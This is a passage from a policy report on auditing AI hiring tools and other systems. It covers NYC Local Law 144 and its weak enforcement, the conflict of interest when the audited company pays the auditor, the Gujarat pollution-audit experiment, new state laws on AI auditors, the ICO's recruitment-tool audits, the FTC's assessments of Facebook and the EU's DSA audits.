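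The rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. This helps small employers, which would have too little data for reliable results on their own, but it can hide the results at any one employer. Suppose a retailer's software advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.6. The auditor combines this with data from other companies on 10,000 applicants, half men and half women, where the men's rate is also 50% and the ratio is 0.95. The combined ratio is 0.94, which the retailer can publish on its website.

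Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. They think the reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington likely include results from the same analyses. The rules may well allow this, but a person applying to JetBlue could not tell whose applicants the figures described.

When there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, which may be invented. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used records of real applicants, and the researchers could not identify the source in the other 9%. The agency's only requirement for test data is an explanation of where it came from. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another audit used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate, so neither result is useful for judging how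 the software treats real people.

Even so, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure and the nine out of 386 in the earlier study count different things. An audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, where the groups are smaller and chance matters more. None came from comparing men with women overall. When the researchers treated each comparison by race, or by race and sex, as a separate set of results, 23% of the sets had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The others had no clear pattern. Some of the low ratios would be worth investigating, but the 53% doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate.

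The auditors calculated impact ratios in different ways. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. They also could not find the type of job in 62% of the audits, but the law does not require that information.

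Some companies made claims that the figures could not support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor announced that tools had "passed", in some cases without knowing the sex or race of the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. The law does not require a pass or fail verdict, so an auditor can set its own test and decide what passes.

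### How well the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city agency's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The agency had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection and would gain business from stricter enforcement. DLA Piper, a law firm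 that advises employers, gives the same main figures.

The 17 are possible violations, and one company could account for several. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the comparison shows that the agency was poor at spotting defects in the audits it read. It doesn't measure how many employers failed to publish a required audit, which is probably the more serious problem.

The agency relied mainly on complaints, but few reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls were misdirected. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even if the helpline had worked perfectly, applicants who never learned that software was involved would not have complained about it.

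In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the agency's commissioner, told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and took an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She added that it had not received a significant number of complaints. Given the results of the helpline tests, this is weak evidence that employers were behaving well.

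The agency told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office, whose expertise it had largely not used. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all of the 17 possible violations, though it might look at some. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the agency no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency had this power and rarely used it.

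Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC under President Biden, took over the city agency in early 2026, after that reply. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in an autumn speech Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws.

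All this makes action under Local Law 144 more likely, but more staff and a new strategy do not show that the agency has brought cases against employers. In August 2026 the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still carried a notice that the agency "will begin enforcement" on 5 July 2023. The page had instructions for filing complaints but no list of enforcement actions or register of audits.

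### Why there are so few audits

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and compared this with an industry estimate that more than 98% use software to track job applications. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because some of that software only stores applications and the law does not cover every tool that ranks them. Nobody has a reliable count of the employers that need an audit.

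Few employers may use covered tools, possibly in part because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using such tools in the city even though nobody was enforcing the law. The employer that kept its tools for jobs elsewhere fits this account. If many companies did the same, the law has changed conduct in a way that a count of audits would miss.

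The narrow definition probably explains more. According to Gerchick and colleagues, Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had shaped it. It also lets employers judge for themselves whether they are covered. Most of those that answered Consumer Reports said they were not, and some were surely right. But a company that doesn't want to publish its figures can tell its recruiters to "consider" the score along with everything else, and then plausibly argue that it needs no audit. Doing so costs almost nothing and avoids paying for an audit that may produce evidence for a lawsuit.

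Neither explanation fits the clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then didn't publish it. They knew that the law applied, so they probably felt safe because enforcement was weak. Weak enforcement also makes the definition easier to abuse, since an employer with a doubtful claim to be exempt need not worry that anyone will test it. Researchers can't demand the information needed to tell how much each explanation matters, but the agency could ask 100 randomly chosen employers that advertise jobs in the city what software they use, what their recruiters do with the scores and whether they have an unpublished audit.

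In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against disparate impact, which she strongly supports. That protection lets workers challenge a practice that disadvantages a group even when nobody intended it. Local Law 144 relies on discrimination law to deal with a bad ratio, so a weaker federal law would make the audits less effective. It might also make employers less afraid to publish them.

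### Whether hiring became fairer

Nobody knows whether the law has made hiring in New York City fairer. Employers did not have to publish impact ratios before July 2023, so there are no earlier figures to compare with current ones. The ratios published since then come only from employers that decided they were covered and chose to comply.

Comparing one year's audits with the next does not yet help much in judging whether hiring software has improved. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports they found for 2023 with a report for 2024. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, while others mixed old and new data. A rise in an impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.85 could mean that the vendor improved the software, that different people applied, or that the auditor added data from other employers.

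The audits also cover only one step in hiring. Software might advance Black and white applicants at equal rates to managers who then mostly hire the white ones. If an employer drops the software to avoid the law, its recruiters may be more or less biased than the software was, and no law makes the employer publish the recruiters' impact ratios.

A convincing study would need data from outside the audits. Researchers could send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, and compare the replies in New York City with those in similar cities that have no such law. Ideally, they would have started before July 2023. They could also ask employers for hiring records from before and after that date, though employers whose records suggest discrimination would be the least likely to share them. No such study of this law appears to exist.

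The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the study covers only current employees, it will exclude applicants the software rejected.

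## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

An employer covered by New York City's law chooses and pays its own auditor, and most other AI assurance works the same way. Under this arrangement, known as auditee pays, auditors depend for their income on the companies they judge. Other industries use it too. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited company hired the auditor directly in every auditing market they knew of.

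### How a client can influence its auditor

Suppose the vendor of hiring software pays an auditor $30,000 a year. The vendor will probably return after a favourable report, which would bring the auditor $150,000 over five years, but may end the relationship at once after a damning one. Without any bribe or discussion, the auditor can settle each doubtful point in the vendor's favour, for example by accepting a weak explanation for missing records or classing a serious fault as minor.

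The vendor can also shop around. It might ask four firms how they would treat applicants whose sex is unknown, and hire the one whose answer suits it best. Even if all four answer sincerely, a reputation for leniency brings in business over time. Price competition makes this worse, because an auditor who has already decided on the conclusion can skip most of the testing and charge less than firms that do it.

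An auditor has more to lose from a harsh report if it also sells the vendor advice. If it earns $300,000 for helping to set up the vendor's AI controls, such a report puts ten times the audit fee at risk. The auditor may also end up judging its own work. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed.

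Even a strict auditor can't do much if the audit has a narrow scope, as HireVue's did, or if the client keeps the report to itself, as auditors in New York say some of their clients have done.

The usual defence of letting companies pay their own auditors is that auditors have reputations to protect. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by a group that campaigns for AI legislation, cites Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron as proof that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor. That threat is real, but it works only if somebody discovers the fraud. False accounts tend to come out when a company runs out of money, whereas a biased hiring tool can go on rejecting people for years without a similar event to expose it.

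Reputation also did less than one might hope in credit rating, where a few famous agencies dominate. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

### What leniency does to the value of a pass

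Suppose 100 companies seek an audit and 20 of them breach the standard. The auditors pass 95% of the 80 sound companies, or 76. They catch 70% of the 20 in breach, so the other six also pass. Of the 82 companies that pass, six, or about 7%, are in breach. Without the audit, a customer with no other information about a company would have put the risk of a breach at 20%, so the pass is useful information.

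If the auditors are lenient and catch only 20% of the breachers, 16 of the 92 companies that pass (17%) are breachers. The customer is little better off than before the audit. A fail is also unreliable, because four of the eight companies that fail are sound.

The result also depends on who applies. If dubious companies want the badge more than honest ones do, as seems to have happened with TRUSTe's privacy seal, 40 of the 100 might be breachers. With lenient auditors, 32 of the 89 passes (36%) would then be false.

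| Breachers among 100 companies | Share of breachers caught | Passes | False passes | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 82 | 6 | 7% |
| 20 | 20% | 92 | 16 | 17% |
| 40 | 70% | 69 | 12 | 17% |
| 40 | 20% | 89 | 32 | 36% |

In general, if *b* is the share of companies that breach the standard, *c* the share of breachers that auditors catch and *s* the share of sound companies that they pass, then

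share of passes that are false = *b*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *c*) + *s*(1 − *b*)].

A customer usually knows none of these three numbers and can't work them out from the pass rate, since an auditor who passes 92 companies in 100 may be lenient or may have good clients. To find out which, somebody has to check the auditor's work independently.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and her colleagues arranged such a check in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its High Court had required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator.

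The system had strict safeguards on paper. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could keep the same client for only three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly $800. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

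The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.

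Engineers from independent colleges then visited the plants without warning and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew how likely these back-checks were but not where they would happen. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the least accurate quarter $700 and the rest $800.

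Near the end of the study, the researchers also back-checked a sample of the plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this was possible. This let them compare ordinary auditors' reports with the plants' actual chimney emissions.

For suspended particulates (fine soot and dust), ordinary auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, whereas the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, but only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it makes the plant look legal without looking suspiciously clean.

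Across all pollutants, auditors reported that about 84% of readings met the standard, but about 56% of back-check readings did. So roughly a third of the readings that auditors called compliant were false, close to the worst case in the table. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, which by the same rough calculation left about 8% of the compliant readings false.

Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system, where the plant could not choose its auditor and someone might check the auditor's work. The same firms, with the same qualifications, reported more truthfully under the new system, which largely rules out the explanation that it merely attracted better auditors.

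Misreporting did not disappear. Under the new system, auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just inside the limit, against 14% in the back-checks.

### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, J-PAL, gives this as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

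A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good evidence that the extreme readings were genuine. The reform reduced pollution at the worst plants but did not clearly bring more plants within the legal limits. The share of readings within those limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

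The way the regulator penalised plants probably explains this. Truthful audits changed behaviour where an accurate report was likely to bring a severe penalty. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half faced a closure warning or the loss of their electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply just as the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised when the bonuses started. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and do no better work, and without random assignment, they would still be competing to please plants even if their work was back-checked.

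About three in ten plants submitted no audit report, and the new system did not change that. The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have begun colluding with the auditors over a longer period. The researchers estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and the cost excludes running pollution equipment.

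Gujarat adopted much of the scheme. Its regulator approved random allocation, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the study. J-PAL describes software that assigns the auditors, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. The plants now pay for the audits, at a fixed price. Regulators can apparently let the auditee pay if it can't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. J-PAL reports no measurement of whether the statewide scheme works as well as the experiment did.

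### Factory auditors and financial auditors

Clothing and electronics brands pay for thousands of inspections of working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had visited that factory before, when the auditors had less training or experience, and when the whole team was male.

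These auditors were not assigned at random, so some of the differences may reflect the factories rather than the auditors. For instance, buyers may be more willing to pay for an audit where they already suspect trouble, and a returning auditor may find fewer violations because the factory has corrected them. But the results point in the same direction as Gujarat's, and they cover many countries and auditing that relies more on judgement. In another study, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that working conditions improved more where auditors were highly trained or monitoring was cooperative, especially where both were true.

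Another remedy is to supervise auditors while the companies they audit continue to pay them. The United States took this approach to financial auditing after the Enron scandal, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine or bar them. Companies still choose their auditors, but a committee of independent directors has to do the hiring.

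In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could inspect with those it could not. The board couldn't inspect some auditors because foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits.

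Supervision also drove some auditors away. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Act. Those that left had done worse audits than those that stayed, and their former clients became more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor. These studies have to rely on indirect signs of audit quality, but they suggest that inspection helps even when the client still pays.

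Inspecting auditors' work helps only up to a point. In 2023, two decades after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the board's inspectors judged that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is presumably lower. Inspection also depends on firms not knowing in advance which audits will be checked. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some of its senior staff had obtained leaked lists of audits that the board planned to inspect and altered past work.

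### What carries over to AI

No one appears to have back-checked AI auditors, so their rate of false passes is unknown. They may be far more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, but their incentives are much the same. Delve and its auditors have been accused of producing rubber-stamped reports, which Delve denies. Back-checks would catch false passes of this kind.

A pollution reading is unusually easy to check. The back-checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same technology as the original auditors, and the law set a numerical limit. Some AI audits are almost as easy to check. A second auditor who calculates impact ratios from the same hiring records should get the same answer, and a second tester can ask the same version of a refund chatbot the same 300 questions.

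Other AI audits are much less clear-cut. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor may have to judge whether a retailer has properly considered how its hiring software affects older applicants. Two honest auditors might disagree. If their pay depended on agreement, they would have a reason to guess each other's answer instead of giving their own. For these audits, a supervisor would do better to examine whether the auditor gathered enough evidence and explained the conclusion, which is roughly what the PCAOB's inspectors do.

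Auditors can be tested more easily on software than on factories. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Making a factory pollute for this purpose would be objectionable, but a regulator could give an auditor a test copy of a chatbot with a false refund deadline planted in its files. The share of such faults that auditors found, say 14 of 20, would be a direct estimate of *c*, at least for faults of that kind.

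AI systems also change faster than textile plants, so a back-checker has to examine the version that the auditor saw. An expert on hiring software may know little about a hospital's diagnostic tool, so a supervisor could assign auditors at random from among those qualified for the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest appointing auditors for more than one year where it takes a long time to understand a client.

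The Gujarat results also depended on a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. Randomly assigning auditors in New York City would probably make audits more accurate, but employers whose software did badly would still face little risk of penalties from the city.

### Britain's plan to certify people first

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. It could certify or register individuals who show they have the right skills, certify processes such as a particular method of auditing for bias, or rely on accreditation of the firms that do the work.

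The government chose to start with people rather than firms or audit processes. Accrediting firms would not mean much yet because too few standards existed. Certifying audit processes can be slow and expensive. The government cited an international scheme for cyber security products in which certification took six months to a year on average and many firms dropped out because of the cost. It also worried that certifying an audit method could suggest that experts agreed on it when they did not.

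The roadmap promised a consortium to build the new profession. The government launched it in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for IT workers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). In its first year, the consortium is due to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to list the information auditors need from their clients. A certificate or register for professionals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors.

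The factory studies suggest that better training should help. The list of information could help auditors insist on seeing evidence that a client would prefer to withhold. But none of the three options changes who hires the auditor. Gujarat's auditors had degrees and government certificates when they were inventing readings, and a voluntary code is unlikely to change the behavior of an auditor who expects to lose a client by following it.

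### What California and Virginia enacted

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with recognised expertise in assessing AI risks. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending it. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

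SB 813 expressly allows an IVO to take payment from the company it assesses, at "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The company can still hire a different IVO the next year, and no company has to hire one at all. An IVO must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but SB 813 doesn't require it to publish what it found at each client.

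An earlier version of the bill would have given companies a much stronger reason to buy certification. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a designated body had certified a developer's AI, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A wrongly granted certificate would then have shifted part of the burden onto the victim. Legislators removed that presumption and later dropped a plan for a state commission to develop audit standards. Under the final law, an audit that follows one of the agency's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

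The second law, AB 1405, is stricter. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. The text, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. A voluntary certificate with no bearing on state law seems to fall outside this definition.

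Registered auditors may not examine systems or controls that they materially designed or ran for the client. They may not assign someone to an audit who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months, and the people doing the audit may not negotiate for a job with the client during it. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit, but the final law lets them start as soon as it ends.

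The audit report has to describe its limits, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. This would make it harder for a client to hide a narrow or obstructed audit from anyone who reads the full report, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the client. Under the law, reasonable payment for an audit is not, by itself, a conflict of interest.

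Enforcement relies on complaints. The agency may investigate an auditor after receiving a report of misconduct, and may remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the state's attorney general. The law doesn't require the agency to inspect audits routinely or repeat any of them. A client that wrongly passes an audit won't complain, and a rejected job applicant will probably never see the report. The auditor's employees are the most likely to make a useful complaint, so the law's protection for whistleblowers may be among its most important clauses.

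Licensed accountants can meet the requirements on reports and independence by following their own profession's rules, and the state's accountancy board would investigate complaints against them. This avoids duplication, but it means two bodies will supervise people doing the same work.

Virginia's HB 797 commissions a study of IVOs but does not set up a licensing scheme. As introduced, it would have let private bodies apply to a state agency for a licence as an IVO, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), a page from a non-profit that tracks Virginia politics. The version that passed, printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), only requires a legislative commission to evaluate whether such a framework is feasible. If the commission recommends the framework, it must also consider licensing. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes IVOs, called the result "landmark"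 legislation, which overstates its effect. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026 and does not appear to have been published by early December.

None of these laws makes a company submit to an audit. Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits of the largest AI developers.

### A supervisor and a common fund

A fuller remedy would combine Gujarat's changes with a permanent supervisor like the PCAOB. In New York City, for example, an employer that needed a bias audit could pay a fixed fee into a common fund. The supervisor would assign a qualified auditor at random, publish the result and have a second auditor repeat one audit in five. If each repeat cost as much as the original, the repeats would add 20% to the cost of auditing, but they would probably cost less because the records would already be in order.

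The supervisor would have to set several fees instead of a flat rate like Gujarat's, because some audits take much more work than others. Software used by one employer for one type of job takes much less work to audit than a system used by hundreds of employers. A single fee would overpay auditors for the first and tempt them to skimp on the second.

Governments could instead pay for audits from taxes, which would spare small companies the cost. But the budget would then depend on politicians' priorities, as it does for New York City's agency. A levy on the companies that use the audited systems is a steadier source of money, and the PCAOB already gets most of its funding from fees on listed companies and brokers.

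Customers could also pool their money without any new law. Fifty employers that use the same hiring software could share the cost of an auditor who answers to them, much as a clothing brand pays for an inspection of its supplier. But other employers that use the software would benefit without contributing. Employers may also be less keen than job applicants to discover a problem, since they could be liable for it.

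### Cost, scarcity and standards that come too soon

Industry groups have resisted even the lighter measures. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents large software companies, opposed AB 1405. At a legislative hearing, opponents urged lawmakers to develop objective standards and professional oversight for AI auditors before creating a register, according to Citizen Portal, a service that reports on public meetings.

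The opponents have a reasonable point about the cost to small firms. Registration fees, ten years of record-keeping and written procedures are a heavier burden for a five-person auditor than for KPMG. If small auditors leave, clients will have less choice and may pay more. The American experience after 2002 suggests that the auditors who leave are often the weaker ones, but a five-person firm that specializes in AI bias is not necessarily a bad auditor.

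Skilled auditors are also scarce. British assurance firms told the government that they struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law and governance, and most train their own staff because suitable courses are rare or expensive. Random assignment would be of little use with only two qualified firms. In Gujarat, though, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use, probably because it paid enough to do the work properly. The shortage in AI may likewise ease somewhat if careful auditors no longer have to compete on price with careless ones.

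The objection about standards is harder to answer. If a supervisor had written detailed tests for chatbots in 2024, those tests would have barely covered agents that can pay refunds or delete databases. Auditors would have kept running them because the rules required it, and companies could have passed without anyone examining their newest systems. SB 813 is meant to prevent this by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly, and AB 1405 refers auditors to recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist.

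Legislatures can set rules about auditors' independence before technical standards exist. Even without agreement on how to measure a chatbot's honesty, a legislature can forbid auditors to check their own work, require them to disclose every fee from a client and make them file their reports with a regulator. A register would also give a future supervisor a list of auditors to inspect. California's register opens in 2029, and by then companies will have spent several more years hiring any auditor they like.

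## Audits and assessments run or required by regulators

Regulators can examine companies themselves or require audits and assessments. Britain's data-protection regulator has itself examined suppliers of hiring software. In the United States, the FTC ordered Facebook to hire an outside assessor after accusing it of misleading users about privacy. The European Union makes the largest online platforms pay for an audit every year. From December 2027 it will also require suppliers of high-risk AI to show that their systems meet the law, though most will assess themselves.

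| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Who examines | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| British audits of hiring software | The regulator, if the company agrees to take part | The regulator's own staff | The company; the public gets a summary without names |
| Facebook's privacy assessments | The FTC's order, with criteria specific to Facebook | A firm hired by Facebook | The FTC; the public later got redacted copies |
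| Yearly audits of large EU platforms | EU law, as the platform interprets it | A firm hired by the platform | EU and national regulators, then the public, with redactions |
| EU checks on high-risk AI | EU law and technical standards | Usually the supplier, sometimes an outside body | Mainly the authorities, on request |

### Britain's audits of hiring software

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited several companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. The tools found possible candidates, scored written applications, or assessed people through games and video interviews. The ICO excluded generative AI and biometric tools such as emotion detection.

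ICO staff read policies and design documents and interviewed privacy and technical employees. They asked every company about the same subjects, which let them see what faults were common. Their published method doesn't include running the software on test applications, so the reviews were closer to management audits than product tests.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) made 296 recommendations in its audits of AI recruitment tools, according to its report *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). The audited companies accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the other 3%.

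Some of the faults were serious. Certain tools let recruiters filter out candidates with particular protected characteristics. Several vendors guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity, often from their names, to check their tools for bias. The ICO found these guesses too inaccurate for that purpose, and candidates often didn't know about them. Other vendors copied millions of profiles from job sites and social media, and several meant to keep them indefinitely. One told the public that it kept profiles for a year, but restarted the year whenever it updated a profile.

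Responsibility was often unclear too. One vendor's privacy policy referred candidates to the employer's policy, which referred them back. Some vendors wrongly classed themselves as "processors", which only follow an employer's instructions and have fewer duties under data-protection law.

One vendor, which ran a large database of potential candidates, had already hired another organisation to test its search tool for bias, but the tests used only artificial data. The ICO found that the vendor was also guessing candidates' sex and ethnicity and letting recruiters filter the results by them. A good result in those tests would not protect a woman from a recruiter who used the filter to exclude women.

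The acceptance rate is a weak measure of success because agreeing to a recommendation is easy, especially when it comes from a regulator that can issue fines, and the companies only had to say what they planned to do. The ICO followed up with the companies that had significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had done work "towards implementing" its recommendations, which could mean anything from initial work to a completed fix. It didn't report how many of the 296 recommendations the companies had carried out, or whether candidates fared any better.

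The companies had also volunteered, so a vendor with more to hide could have declined. Because the ICO didn't name the companies, an employer can't tell whether its own supplier took part. The ICO (2024) did publish questions for employers to ask before buying such a tool, and these may help more deployers than the audits do.

### How PwC passed Facebook

The FTC's 2012 order required Facebook to have an outside professional assess its privacy controls every two years. The first assessment, which covered August 2012 to February 2013, concluded that the privacy programme was operating effectively, according to Facebook's (2013) covering letter to the FTC. The accounting firm PwC reached a similar conclusion for the two years to February 2017, in an assessment that the privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained in redacted form through a freedom-of-information request.

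By then Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of up to 87 million Facebook users. About 270,000 people had installed a personality-quiz app, and Facebook's settings let the app collect their friends' data too. The collection ran from 2014 to 2016, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*, so it overlapped with the periods covered by two assessments.

The public documents don't fully explain how PwC missed this, but the design of the assessment probably contributed a lot. It was an attestation engagement, in which PwC examined a statement by Facebook's management that its controls were working and judged it against criteria specific to the company. Facebook had settings that restricted what friends' apps could collect, but they were hard to find. An assessor could confirm that those settings worked without asking whether ordinary users knew about them.

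After a yearlong investigation, the FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had used deceptive disclosures and settings to undermine users' privacy choices, and that many users didn't know their friends' apps could collect their data. It also alleged that Facebook had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order.

The 2019 order changed the rules for the assessor, who must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely mainly on what Facebook's management says. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor. Facebook must also tell the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovering that someone has compromised the data of 500 or more users. This deadline matters because Facebook had learned of the Cambridge Analytica transfer from a newspaper in December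 2015, in the middle of a period for which PwC later gave Facebook a passing assessment.

Some evidence suggests that the new method works better. In 2023 the FTC said that the assessor under the new order had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme of Meta, Facebook's parent company, so this time the regulator had findings it could act on. Meta rejected the FTC's wider accusations. The assessor and the programme had both changed since 2017, so the stricter method may not be the only reason for the difference.

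### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires operators of online platforms and search engines used by about 10% or more of the EU's population each month to pay for an independent audit every year. According to Peers (*Digital Services Act*, 2026), the European Commission designated ChatGPT as one of these search engines in August 2026, so the requirement now covers one of the most widely used AI products.

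The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty. "Positive" means that the platform complied, "positive with comments" that it broadly complied but should improve something, and "negative" that it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the conclusions on individual duties are more informative than the overall opinion. Auditors can decline to reach a conclusion if they can't get enough evidence.

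Several duties concern the AI that ranks posts and chooses advertisements. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations and offer at least one version of them that doesn't use profiling. They must label advertisements, say who paid for them and keep a public, searchable archive. They must also assess and reduce what the DSA calls systemic risks, including harm to children, elections and fundamental rights.

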